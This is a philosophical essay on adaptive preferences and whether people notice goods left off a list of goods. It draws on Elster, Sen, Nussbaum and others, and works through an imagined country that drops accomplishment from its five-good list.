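# Adaptive preferences and whether people notice goods missing from a list

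## Lists of goods and preferences that adapt

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes because of what is available, without judging the options on their merits. The social theorist Jon Elster brought the term into philosophy in the early 1980s. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum then applied the idea to debates about poverty and the position of women. They worried that people who have very little may learn not to want more, and say that they are content.

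Philosophers, governments and builders of automated systems draw up lists of what is good for people, and any such list may leave something out. The usual reply, that people will notice the gap and correct the list, depends on their feeling the lack of what was left out. If wants shrink to fit what is on offer, people living in a world arranged around an incomplete list might miss nothing.

### What a list can leave out

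Hedonist theories of well-being hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and desire theories that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. In his 1984 classification, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and criticizes, Derek Parfit called a third family objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Aristotle is the ancient example and Nussbaum a modern one. Nussbaum's *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) gives ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

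Nussbaum's list sets out only the minimum that a just society owes each citizen, and she leaves people free to hold fuller views of what life is for. Problems arise when a society, an institution or a machine treats a finite list of goods as everything worth promoting for its own sake. An unlisted good is something good for people in itself that such a list leaves out.

One reason to expect goods to be missing from a list is that someone who believes in several basic goods with nothing in common has no single standard for testing candidates, as a hedonist does with pleasure. Critics complain that the resulting lists are arbitrary. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* tries to answer this charge. The complaint is usually about the items on the list, but it applies at least as well to omissions, since nobody can show that a list is complete without a principle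 that generates its items.

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives more historical reasons. He thinks that when India became independent in 1947, it was sensible to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet changed that. His other example is feminist economics, which drew attention to freedoms that earlier writers had recognized only vaguely or not at all, such as freedom from fixed family roles and from being belittled in ordinary speech. Only this second case is an omission in the strict sense, because India's priorities were reasonable in 1947, whereas freedom from an imposed family role was presumably good for people long before any economist wrote about it, so the older lists were wrong to leave it out.

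Sen points out that leaving a capability off a final list gives it zero weight in every exercise, whatever the circumstances. Suppose a planner scores a society by adding up the listed goods, each multiplied by a weight: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An unlisted good adds nothing to the score, and supplying it lowers the score whenever that takes time, money or land that a listed good could use. So even a well-meaning, competent planner lets the unlisted good dwindle, unless it helps produce something on the list, and a more competent planner lets it dwindle further.

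Short lists are not dangerous in themselves. Sen helped design the United Nations' Human Development Index, which rests on a deliberately minimal set of capabilities that existing statistics could measure. He defends such lists as long as their users remember what they are for. A government would be forgetting the index's purpose if it treated the index as a full account of the good life and based its policies on it.

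### Revision needs a signal

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether to endorse a list. Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice without one is too vague to condemn anything. Sen objects to a canonical list that theorists choose without public discussion, and in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) he compares a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum. Nussbaum calls her own list open-ended, has changed it over the years and expects to change it again, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that some philosophers have viewed it as definitive. The two are close in that both want a revisable list, which people may change when reflection or public discussion shows a good to be missing.

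Feminists complained that the human rights tradition had neglected violence in the home and sexual harassment at work, and proposed adding rights against both. Nussbaum wrote the proposal into her list. If omissions are regularly corrected in this way, they are temporary and perhaps not very serious.

However, permission to revise a list has no effect unless someone who can change it receives evidence that a good is missing. Such evidence is a revision signal. It may be a complaint, regret, testimony from someone who has had the good, or a philosophical argument. In the feminist case, the signal was easy to notice. Sen judges claims about rights and capabilities by whether they would survive open and informed discussion. This test applies only to claims that somebody has already made, so even an open discussion will not consider a good that nobody has thought to claim.

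Sen sees part of this difficulty. He insists that public reasoning must include views from "a certain distance", a phrase he borrows from Adam Smith, because people judge their own sentiments badly from the inside. Foreigners, dissidents and minorities can then report on goods that the majority has never had. This helps, but it depends on outsiders having a different perspective. If every country worked from the same list, foreigners would overlook the same goods as natives.

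The feminist precedent offers some reassurance. People who had grown up inside fixed family roles did come to see those roles as a deprivation, so habit does not always stop people from objecting. But the history of corrected lists contains only the omissions that somebody found, and it gives no estimate of the rest. The goods in question were also easy to see. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concedes that her list contains many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves, and that many people have refused to grant to women on equal terms with men. A woman without political rights could at least see that her brother had them, but a good that nobody has is harder to identify.

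### The fox and the grapes

The stock illustration of an adaptive preference is one of Aesop's fables. In the V.S. Vernon Jones version, reprinted in Fables of Aesop's *The Fox and the Grapes*, a hungry fox jumps repeatedly for grapes on a high trellis but cannot reach them. He walks off with an air of dignity, remarking that he had thought the grapes were ripe but now sees that they are quite sour.

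Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, from the fable. The chapter on adaptive preferences opens with La Fontaine's French version, in which a nearly starving fox declares the grapes too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining. Perhaps it was better for the fox, but anyone who relies on complaints to find out what others lack would not learn that the fox had gone without.

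Elster criticizes the kind of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he cannot have them. Elster argues that if an arrangement produced a preference, it is difficult to justify the arrangement by appealing to that preference.

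The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* adds a correction that turns out to be important. The fox in the fable makes a mistake, because the grapes are not sour. In a purer case he would simply stop wanting them, and then he would believe nothing false. One can cure the first fox by handing him a grape, or by showing him another animal enjoying one. The second fox has no error to correct. He also differs from a Buddhist or a Stoic, who sets out to want less and can say why. The fox's wants change through a blind causal process, "behind his back". (Elster separates this from learning, and from manipulation by somebody else.)

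The preface then turns to the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. Elster insists that a theory that tells us to satisfy preferences would then give no guidance, since whatever anyone did would satisfy them. Similarly, people whose wants adapted completely would be content under any list of goods, so their contentment would be no evidence for the list they lived under. The more real people's wants adapt, the weaker their approval is as a check on a list, even if their wants never adapt completely.

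Sour grapes is the narrower of two kinds of adaptation, because it applies only to people who give up a desire they once had, as the fox did. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum observes that Elster's account covers only this kind, while Sen's covers people who never had the desire, because they have lived without the good all their lives or have heard that it is not for the likes of them. She thinks this second kind, lifelong habituation, includes most of the interesting cases involving women.

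Nussbaum opens her chapter with an example from fiction, Rabindranath Tagore's "Letter from a Wife". A doctor is upset by the filthy state of the women's quarters in a house and assumes that the women suffer from it constantly. The wife writes that he was wrong, because it had rarely occurred to her that there was any pain or deprivation in it. Nussbaum found a similar case in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, among severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had known nothing else, and until a government programme came to the village, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not regard themselves as malnourished.

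Sour grapes, in which someone stops wanting what they couldn't get, leaves evidence of the earlier desire. The fox may remember jumping, other animals may have watched him, and he might want the grapes again if the trellis were lower. With lifelong habituation, a person has no earlier desire to remember and no moment of loss, which more or less rules out regret and makes complaint unlikely. That leaves only argument and the testimony of people who have lived differently to show that a good is missing.

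The line between wanting and not wanting is blurred in practice. Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum writes about, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She always thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she took it to be part of a woman's lot and did not think she had a right that her husband was violating. Nussbaum concludes that awareness comes in two stages: people first see that their situation is bad, and then see that they are entitled to a better one. Vasanti had reached only the first stage, and a person in that position may suffer a good deal without doing anything that would alert a list-maker.

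### From satisfaction to the list itself

Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are. An opportunity counts whether or not the person uses it. For example, Gandhi on hunger strike ate as little as a famine victim but had the option to eat.

Capability theorists prefer to measure capabilities chiefly because preferences adapt. In a passage that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen wrote that a person who is ill, hungry and badly housed can still score high on happiness or the fulfilment of desire after learning to have "realistic" desires. He cites a survey near Calcutta in which widows, a group in notably poor health, hardly ever called their health poor. A government that measured satisfaction would conclude that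 such people need little and favour the status quo, while one that measured capabilities would check whether they have enough food and can see a doctor.

This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the investigator already knows that health is a good. Nussbaum says that some adaptation is harmless, like that of a child who gives up wanting to fly, and that telling it from the harmful kind requires a prior account of the central goods, which her list supplies. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, reconstructs the view behind Nussbaum's early work as defining adaptive preferences as those that fail to recognize the value of goods on the list. On this reading, a person who has lost all interest in an unlisted good does not have an adaptive preference, so the definition cannot pick out the cases that would show the list to be incomplete.

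Sen and Nussbaum use the idea of adaptive preferences to ask whether satisfaction is hiding the lack of a good that they recognize. When the idea is applied to goods missing from a list, the question becomes whether adaptation can keep anyone from recognizing the good at all. Robeyns comes close to this question when she warns that a group brought up to have low aspirations may leave certain capabilities off a list that it draws up democratically. But she is concerned with goods that the group wrongly thinks are out of reach, and an outside theorist could still name them.

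Theorists also rely partly on what other people want. Nussbaum derives her list from a philosophical argument about human dignity, through which she could in principle identify a good that nobody desires. But she also says that desire has a heuristic role in arriving at the list and a limited role in justifying it. If nobody wants a thing, even a philosopher loses one of the ordinary ways of discovering that it belongs on the list.

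The two cases also differ in how easily the problem can be noticed. Sen realized that satisfaction was a poor guide because what the widows near Calcutta reported did not match what was known of their health. When a good is missing from the list, no such mismatch appears, because people have everything on the list and also say they are satisfied.

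## How a revision could fail without manipulation

With four premises, the worry about adaptive preferences becomes an argument that people could keep living under a faulty list even though they are free to change it.

1. Optimizing for a list makes unlisted goods scarce.
2. A revision starts only if people register that something is missing.
3. People who live without a good stop feeling the lack of it, or never learn to feel it.
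4. Nothing else tells them that the good is missing.

So the list stays as it is.

In premise 2, registering a lack means becoming aware of it by any route. Premise 3 rules out the direct route, which is people's own dissatisfaction. Premise 4 rules out the indirect routes, such as argument, old records and reports from people who live differently. If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows even if nobody has lied, censored anything or tried to change what anyone wants. Manipulation, the deliberate shaping of other people's beliefs or wants to serve one's own ends, is a separate way for a revision to fail.

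### One country, two generations

Imagine a country whose administration works from a list of five goods: health, safety, comfort, company and entertainment. The administration is honest and competent, and everyone gets plenty of all five. The list leaves out accomplishing hard things oneself. Assume that this is good for people in itself, apart from any pleasure or profit it brings. (A reader who doubts this can substitute another good.)

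People have less and less occasion to do hard things, though nobody forbids them. The administration closes a boatyard where people keep getting hurt and gives the land to a clinic. Furniture arrives ready-made and is better than most people could build. Schools drop long, difficult exercises because pupils dislike them and nothing depends on the results any more. Each of these changes raises the country's score on the five listed goods.

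Suppose a boatbuilder is forty when her yard closes. She misses the work and complains. An official goes through the list of goods with her and finds that she is healthy, safe, comfortable and in good company, but perhaps a little bored, so he arranges better entertainment. The administration has heard her complaint, but has treated it as a shortage of something already on the list. Ten years later she says that boatbuilding was cold work and that factory hulls are better anyway. Both statements are partly true, and she no longer wants to go back. Some of her old colleagues never liked the yard and are better off without it, so even the first generation's testimony is mixed.

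Her children have never wanted to build anything. They know her stories about frozen fingers and a hull that split after two winters' work, and the stories make them think of discomfort, danger and waste. They admire her and are glad to have been spared. As adults, they sit on the committee that reviews the list every ten years. They take the job seriously and ask everyone what is missing. People ask for better food and shorter queues, and the committee keeps the same five goods on the list.

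Suppose that a few old people do tell the committee that they miss the feeling of having achieved something. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, gives a reason to doubt that an administration could supply this feeling directly, perhaps with puzzles that anyone can solve in an afternoon. He argues that art, science, athletics and chess can be deeply satisfying, but only to people who have some independent goal, such as getting it right or beating the opposition. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their struggle because they thought they might win. The satisfaction is a by-product of pursuing such a goal, so an administration that aimed directly at the satisfaction would leave out what produces it.

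### How a want can disappear

Elster distinguishes adaptation from other ways the boatbuilder might have lost her wish to build boats. In adaptation, her wants shift because the option has gone, and she neither decides on the change nor notices it. She might instead have learned from trying a life of leisure that she judged it better. She might have planned her own character, deliberately coming to want what was left once she saw that the yard would never reopen, as a Stoic would advise. Or the administration might have manipulated her with a campaign against boatbuilding.

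Elster also distinguishes precommitment, in which people change their options but not their wants. His example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens. A boatbuilder who sold her tools to keep herself from going back would be doing the same, although her wants might then adapt to her choice.

The differences matter to the committee. If she learned that leisure suits her better, her contentment is some evidence that the country lost little when the yard closed. If she trained herself to want less, she can still describe what she gave up. If she adapted, her contentment is no evidence either way. But the committee sees only that she is content. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, a review of Elster's work, Mongin (1991) points out that habit and learning look alike from the outside. A farmer who returns to the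 country after working in the city may be acting on what he has learned about both lives, or he may be addicted to the one he grew up with.

*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) shows that Elster has trouble distinguishing adaptation from character planning. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but presumably planning has causes too. He says that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so does the onset of hunger, and nobody thinks that hunger is a defective want. He also says that drives shape adapted preferences, while in planning people's preferences about their own preferences shape what they want. Colburn answers with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife who has learned to want to be obedient, and who therefore unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A higher-order preference shapes what she wants, but she has hardly planned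 her character. Colburn proposes that adaptation involves influences of which the person is necessarily unaware. The four premises don't require a settled definition, since they depend only on wants fading for reasons unconnected with the merits of what people wanted.

Elster suggests two effects by which an observer might recognize adaptation. Adapted wants tend to overshoot, shrinking further than the situation requires, and people who adapt tend to downgrade what is out of reach, whereas planners upgrade what they can have. Mongin finds the first idea promising but untested. The second is hard to state in ordinary utility theory, because utility scales have no fixed zero. Suppose the boatbuilder once scored boatbuilding at 5 and leisure at 3. If boatbuilding drops to 1, she has downgraded what she lost; if leisure rises to 7, she has upgraded what she has. But the resulting pairs, (1,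 3) and (5, 7), differ only by the addition of 4 to both numbers, so on such a scale they describe the same preferences.

There is no change to detect in her children, and Mongin raises a doubt that applies to them. Elster discusses how people before and after the Industrial Revolution would rank three societies: the pre-industrial one, the industrial one that came about, and a fairer industrial one. Mongin objects that this credits pre-industrial people with a premonition of the society to come. Shoppers can rank goods they cannot afford, but it is much less clear that people can rank a way of life they have never encountered. If someone asks the boatbuilder's daughter whether she would like to have built a boat, she may have no idea, and on the committee's form that looks the same as having nothing to request.

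### Contentment that suits the rulers

Contentment with a poor arrangement usually suits whoever runs it, but that doesn't show that they caused it. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have, by controlling information, the mass media and upbringing. Elster attacked this argument in *Sour Grapes*, and Lukes (2021) quotes and answers the attack in *Power: A Radical View*.

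Elster finds the passage ambiguous. It could mean that rulers deliberately make their subjects resigned. He thinks this implausible because he takes resignation to be essentially a by-product, a state that nobody can bring about by aiming at it. It could also mean that the subjects are resigned because this benefits the rulers. Elster replies that the benefit doesn't explain the resignation unless someone shows how it brings the resignation about.

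Lukes replies that he sees no reason why rulers could not instil resignation on purpose, though he agrees that anyone who accuses them of it needs evidence. He also denies that power has to be deliberate, since it can shape people's desires without anyone intending this. Finally, he thinks there may sometimes be a feedback mechanism of the kind Elster asks for, one that rewards subjects for being useful to their rulers.

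Lukes seems right on the first point. Elster's claim about by-products is plausible when people try to change themselves, since nobody becomes spontaneous by an effort of will, but parents and teachers shape other people's wants all the time. Lukes quotes John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian men, who wanted their wives to be willing, not merely obedient, and used "the whole force of education" to make them so. If Mill was right, the women accepted their position partly because men had manipulated them.

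But the four premises require only that wants can adapt without a manipulator, which is a weaker claim than Elster's and is compatible with manipulation in other cases. Lukes (2012) accepts this in an encyclopedia entry on power, where he describes adaptation as people's own disposition to fit their desires to what they think feasible, which power may then encourage. In the imagined country, the administration closed the yard because of the accidents. It has an easier time because the boatbuilder stopped complaining, but her wants would have faded just the same if her contentment had been a nuisance to it.

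The argument may seem to rely on a grander theory, that societies somehow produce the beliefs they need to survive. Rosen criticizes that theory, which he associates with Marx, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*. The theory also doesn't require deliberate deception, since it holds that people accept unjust rule because something about the structure of their society leads them to. Rosen objects that there is no good evidence that societies generally produce the beliefs they need, and no known mechanism by which they could. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed, since natural selection explains how the benefit produces the neck, but social theorists have no comparable explanation for beliefs that help a society survive.

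This is a strong objection to the theory of ideology, but it does not affect premise 3. That premise is about individuals, whose wants adapt to what is available whether or not this helps preserve their society.

Without a manipulator, people also lose one way to find out what has happened to them. A propaganda campaign leaves orders and budgets behind, and someone involved may eventually talk. In the imagined country, a journalist could read every administration file and find only sensible decisions about accidents and furniture.

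### Nussbaum's filter and the democratic list

To guard against habituated wants, Nussbaum holds that if people do not want something on her list because of injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit, their not wanting it is no reason to withhold it. Lukes quotes her example of a woman without property rights or formal education, whose family will very likely beat her if she looks for work outside the home. If this woman endorses modesty and self-denial, Nussbaum says, it is not clear that her endorsement should be the last word.

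The imagined country's list has five goods instead of Nussbaum's ten. A man there avoids doctors because his family always has. Health is on the list, so the filter discounts his reluctance, and the administration keeps a clinic open for him. The boatbuilder's daughter, also out of habit, has no interest in doing anything difficult. Accomplishment is not on the list, so the filter does not apply, and her lack of interest counts as an ordinary preference that the administration should respect. The filter therefore discounts habits that could lead people to remove a good from the list, but not habits that keep them from adding one.

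Using Nussbaum's own list would help somewhat. None of her ten headings names accomplishment, but practical reason and play come close. A sympathetic reader could interpret one of them broadly enough to include it, but would still need a reason to do so.

Nussbaum relies partly on informed desire to correct the list, and does not expect the filter to do this. Informed desire is roughly what people want when they have the relevant information and nobody is intimidating them. She gives it more weight than ordinary desire, which may reflect habit and fear. Lukes cites her observation that women who joined development groups in Andhra Pradesh soon stopped thinking well of traditions of deference. Nussbaum also gives weight to one-way preferences, which people acquire by experiencing a good and do not wish to reverse.

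Informed desire is a better test than satisfaction, and it can in principle reveal a good that no list contains, but informing people about such a good is difficult. The women in Andhra Pradesh came to want a standing that other people already had. To inform the boatbuilder's children about accomplishment, however, someone would have to know that it was worth mentioning, and would probably have to let them try it, since a description of two winters in a boatyard is not very attractive. An administration that fully informed its citizens about health, safety, comfort, company and entertainment would think it had met Nussbaum's condition, even if it had never mentioned accomplishment.

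Nussbaum (2014) writes that the presence of capabilities in a society motivates people and prevents "pessimistic adaptive preferences". If she is right, providing the listed goods helps sustain the desires that keep them on the list. People who grow up with clinics expect health care and would protest if the clinics closed. Desires for unlisted goods lack this support, so the gap between how much people want listed and unlisted goods may widen over time.

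Letting people choose the list democratically doesn't remove the problem. In the discussion that LibreTexts reprints, Robeyns warns about groups with low aspirations, whose members wrongly think some capabilities are out of reach. The children on the committee are slightly different, because hard accomplishments don't occur to them even though they don't think such things are impossible.

Robeyns adds that people may have a capability but not use it because they wrongly believe that it is closed to them or that they ought not to choose it. A theorist who assumes that their preferences are sound will attribute this to free choice, which she is supposed to respect under the capability approach. A visiting capability theorist could make the same mistake in the imagined country. Anyone there may build a boat but nobody does, so she might report that the citizens have the option and are not interested.

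Elster's essay on public discussion supports Robeyns. He favours open debate, but warns that even in a good society it would be vulnerable to adaptive preferences, conformity and wishful thinking. He would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it had been unanimous, because unanimity may show only that people have come to want what they saw others wanting. By that standard, the committee's unanimous vote for the five goods is poor evidence that five is the right number.

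### What would break each premise

Formal results support premise 1, that optimizing for listed goods makes unlisted goods scarce, but the premise doesn't hold for unlisted goods that help produce listed ones. As long as health depends on surgeons who spend years mastering a difficult craft, the administration has to preserve some difficult accomplishment, at least for surgeons. The premise also fails if the administration leaves people enough spare time and materials to pursue unlisted goods on their own.

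The running example has a further weakness, because its list includes entertainment, and chess and mountaineering are entertainments. By Elster's account they come with an independent goal, so a country full of chess clubs would contain plenty of hard things to do. Saving the premise requires arguing either that easier amusements would crowd out the clubs or that winning a chess match is no substitute for building a boat that somebody needs. Both claims are plausible but not obvious.

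Premise 2, that revision starts only when people notice something is missing, would be false in a country that routinely varied its arrangements. The administration could reopen a boatyard in one district every ten years, whether or not anyone had asked for it, and observe the results. Such trials cost money and may cause injuries, and officials who believe their list is complete will see little point in them. The premise therefore describes a common practice that a cautious society could change.

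Some striking evidence supports premise 3, that people stop feeling the lack. Sen cites a survey carried out in Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 2.5% of the widows called themselves ill or in indifferent health, against 48.5% of the widowers. Robeyns reports a British study by Tania Burchardt, who followed people born in 1970 and found that their aspirations depended on their social and economic background. But Robeyns also quotes David Clark, who concluded in 2009 that the evidence from development studies gives only limited support to the adaptation argument and is not always easy to interpret.

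People may stay silent out of prudence. The political scientist James Scott, whom Lukes discusses, studied slaves, serfs and untouchables and argued that their apparent consent was mostly a performance for the powerful. Among themselves, they imagined their domination reversed or abolished. They revolted often and almost always failed, which suggests to Scott that they were too hopeful. Perhaps some of the Calcutta widows also knew that they were ill and saw no use in saying so.

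Scott's evidence counts against premise 3 for harsh societies, but it is less reassuring about gentle ones. He holds that coercion all but prevents willing compliance, because people who obey under threat have no need to persuade themselves that they want to. Lukes calls this hypothesis "by no means obviously true" and suspects that Scott's cases, all of them brutal, favour Scott's conclusion. In the imagined country nobody threatens anyone, so people have no reason to hide a grievance, and those who say they miss nothing probably mean it.

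Elster also describes counter-adaptive preferences, in which people want a thing more because they cannot have it, as with forbidden fruit. If this were the usual reaction, scarcity would make the signal stronger. This reaction is less likely where nobody has forbidden anything.

Premise 3 must also hold for very nearly everyone. Elster notes that a majority may consist of conformists who would each have left it if there had been a minority to join. So a few people who still wanted to build boats might find more support than they expected, as long as officials did not record their complaint as boredom.

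Premise 4, that nothing else supplies the signal, is the most open to challenge of the four. Even after adaptation had removed complaints, the boatbuilder's grandchildren could read memoirs in which explorers and mathematicians described their hardest years as their best. A philosopher who had never felt the lack of anything could still ask whether a life spent receiving good things is missing something. Foreigners who build their own boats might visit. Robeyns also describes methods for drawing out aspirations that people have not formed. In one, which Solava Ibrahim developed for grassroots projects, people reflect critically on their lives, work out what better conditions would be and plan how to get them.

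None of these sources is certain to work. Readers may take the memoirs as records of suffering, as the boatbuilder's children took her stories. Elster points out that speakers in a public debate have to appeal to the common good and cannot just say that a proposal suits them. If everyone understands the common good as the five listed goods, a plea for a boatyard will sound like a request for public money to support a hobby. Time for debate is also limited, and a committee with one afternoon will probably spend it on the food and the queues. Facilitators can help people think, but someone has to invite them, and people who are content may see no reason to.

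These obstacles make any given attempt less likely to succeed, but premise 4 requires every attempt to fail for as long as the list is in force. A book can sit unread for two hundred years and then persuade someone. If adaptation alone protects the list, without censorship, a good like accomplishment is more likely to be added late, after several generations have gone without it, than never. Accomplishment is easy to rediscover because people have praised difficult achievements for as long as they have been writing. The argument is more troubling for a good that nobody has yet described, because there would be no memoirs of it to read and no foreigners who had it.

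## Philosophical tests for adapted preferences

The committee in the imagined country takes everyone's contentment at face value. It would do better with a test that separated contentment worth trusting from contentment that only reflects the options people have had. Philosophers have proposed several such tests, mostly to explain what is wrong when people seem to accept poverty or abuse. A preference fails a procedural test because of how the person came to have it, and fails a substantive test because it turns the person away from something good.

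The boatbuilder, who came to disparage her old trade, and her daughter, who never wanted to build anything, are useful test cases. They can be compared with one of Nussbaum's examples, an adult who dreamed in childhood of becoming the best opera singer in the world and has since settled happily for an ordinary career. Nobody thinks her preferences need correcting. The committee needs a test that accepts the would-be singer's preferences but casts doubt on the boatbuilder's and especially the daughter's, without relying on a list that already includes accomplishment.

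### How the preference came about

Elster objects to adapted preferences because he thinks they are not autonomous, but he never says what autonomy is. Colburn shows that this makes the objection circular. Elster considers several definitions, rejects them all and ends up treating autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever is left after removing the desires that irrational mechanisms produce. But to know which desires to remove, one must already know what is wrong with the mechanisms that produce them, and Elster's answer is that those mechanisms undermine autonomy.

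Without a definition, the committee has only Elster's description of the mechanism, in which a person's want changes, without their noticing, because an option is out of reach. As a test, this correctly includes the boatbuilder. But it also wrongly includes the singer if her ambition faded without her noticing, as childhood ambitions usually do, and it wrongly excludes the daughter, who never had a want that could change.

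Colburn defines people as autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They must be disposed to judge their pursuits valuable on reflection, and that reflection must be independent. Covert influence destroys independence. An influence is covert when it has to stay hidden from the person, because it would no longer explain her preference if she knew about it.

Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream at the interval and think they want it for its own merits. If a woman finds out about the trick and still wants some, either she has reasons of her own or she regards the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the flashed frames don't explain a preference that she sincerely holds.

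Colburn's definition can apply even in a country where nobody is trying to influence people as the cinema manager does. It covers the fox, who could not go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach. An official could use this test by pointing out to the boatbuilder that she began to criticize boatbuilding only after the yard closed. If this makes her doubt her preference, it was probably adaptive. If she replies that her hands hurt and that she likes her mornings free, she has reasons of her own. The singer would pass as long as she can admit that she gave up opera because she wasn't good enough, and would fail only if she had talked herself into thinking that opera is ridiculous.

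However, the daughter passes too. If someone asks why difficult work doesn't interest her, she may correctly answer that she grew up without it. Knowing this doesn't change her mind, just as knowing why she speaks her mother tongue doesn't make her want to speak another language.

Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and does not say whether it is sufficient, which leaves some room for a stricter test. One could add that people decide for themselves only among options they know something about. Colburn's own example of an unreflective but autonomous person is a talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever consciously weighing it against music. He mentions that she was aware of her alternatives, which the daughter was not. But everyone is ignorant of nearly all the lives they could have led, so the extra condition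 would have to specify which kinds of ignorance matter, and the obvious way to do that is to say which of the unknown lives are good.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner cares less about where a preference came from. He considers an adapted preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, provided that she could autonomously keep it. Breakey quotes and defends this test in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, giving the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game, so stopping her from playing would harm her, despite how her preference began.

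The singer easily passes Bruckner's test, which needs no list of goods. The boatbuilder probably passes too, and her daughter almost certainly does, because she would look over her comfortable life and approve of it. Breakey expects most people to endorse their adapted preferences, because they want to be happy and hopeless desires make them unhappy. He makes an exception for misguided adaptation. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus described fourteen-year-old girls who saw that men valued them only for the pleasure they could give, and so put their hopes in adorning themselves. Breakey thinks they were unaware of other ways to be happy, so they might not have endorsed their preference if they had known more.

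The daughter may be in the same position as these girls, but only someone who already suspected that hard accomplishments make for a good life would think to tell her so. If she reflects only on what she already knows, she will probably return to her original view.

### What the preference is for

Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains why Nussbaum thinks it is a mistake to judge preferences by their history. In one example, a singer's change of heart was good even though it may have been entirely unconscious. Nussbaum therefore judges preferences by her list of central capabilities instead.

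Nussbaum does not think more information or better conditions for reflection would be enough either. An Indian organization of self-employed women made educational videos to show women that they had more options. She observes that nobody would have called it progress if the videos had persuaded women to stay shut indoors or to think of beatings as their natural lot. People approve of the videos because they already think self-respect and economic agency are good. So her filter discounts a habitual preference against a listed good but counts an equally habitual preference for one.

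Neither the singer nor the daughter has an adapted preference under her test, because being the world's best at opera is not a central good and accomplishment is not on the list. Adding accomplishment might not change the result for the daughter. Terlazzo notices that in all Nussbaum's examples, an unjust deprivation caused the preference. If the definition requires both that deprivation caused the preference and that the deprivation was unjust, the daughter's indifference still doesn't qualify, because nobody wronged her by closing a dangerous boatyard.

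Terlazzo gives a reason not to list every plausible good. She distinguishes two ways in which a state with an official list can fail to respect people who reject something on it. It can force them to live by the list, which Nussbaum rules out by offering people opportunities that they may decline. It can also refuse to recognize their convictions as valuable, and Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences fails in this second way. If she is right, a longer list would officially discount the considered views of more people, including some who have thought about hard work and concluded that it is overrated.

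Serene Khader also came to prefer a substantive test. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), she used examples from development work to argue that tests of autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and guide public institutions poorly. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* defines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that we believe they might be persuaded to change if they examined them critically and experienced better conditions. By her definition, such preferences need not be irrational or unconscious.

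On this definition, the daughter's indifference is adaptive only if hard accomplishment is part of basic flourishing, and an investigator from her own country would say it isn't. She is healthy, safe and in good company, so the investigator would also judge that she grew up in favourable conditions. The requirement about persuasion is more promising because it concerns what people would want if their circumstances changed, which someone could test by reopening a yard. But Khader's definition requires the new conditions to be better, and an investigator with a list of five goods would think the daughter already lives in the best conditions available.

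### The dilemma, and some ways around it

Tests of a preference's history don't require a list of goods, but harmless adjustments like the singer's fail the simplest of them. Colburn's and Bruckner's tests mostly avoid this problem, but the daughter's preference passes them too. Tests of a preference's content separate harmless adjustments from harmful ones, but only for someone who already knows what is good. A committee looking for a missing good therefore seems to have to choose between a test that doesn't consider what is good and one that requires the committee to know this already.

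The substantive tests may even make the gap harder to find. Begon raises the worry that Nussbaum's method is circular, because people with reliable preferences help settle the list, and preferences are reliable only if they favour what is on the list. In the imagined country, the preferences of people who care nothing for accomplishment would count as reliable, and their agreement would then support a list that omits it.

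Neither simple way of combining the two kinds of test avoids the errors of both. A test that requires a preference both to have a suspect history and to turn people away from a recognized good misses every preference that the substantive test misses, including the daughter's. A test that requires only one of these faults includes every preference with a suspect history, so if the procedural test classifies the singer's preference as adapted, the combined test does too.

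Begon offers a different kind of mixed account, which she calls substantive proceduralist. She also draws a distinction that is more useful here, and restates it in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020). An adaptive preference may be an unreliable guide to the person's own interests or to just policy. For example, a malnourished mother may prefer that her children eat first, because she cares more about them than about herself or because she expects them to look after her later. Her preference may be quite rational, yet it would be wrong for a government to conclude that she is entitled to less food.

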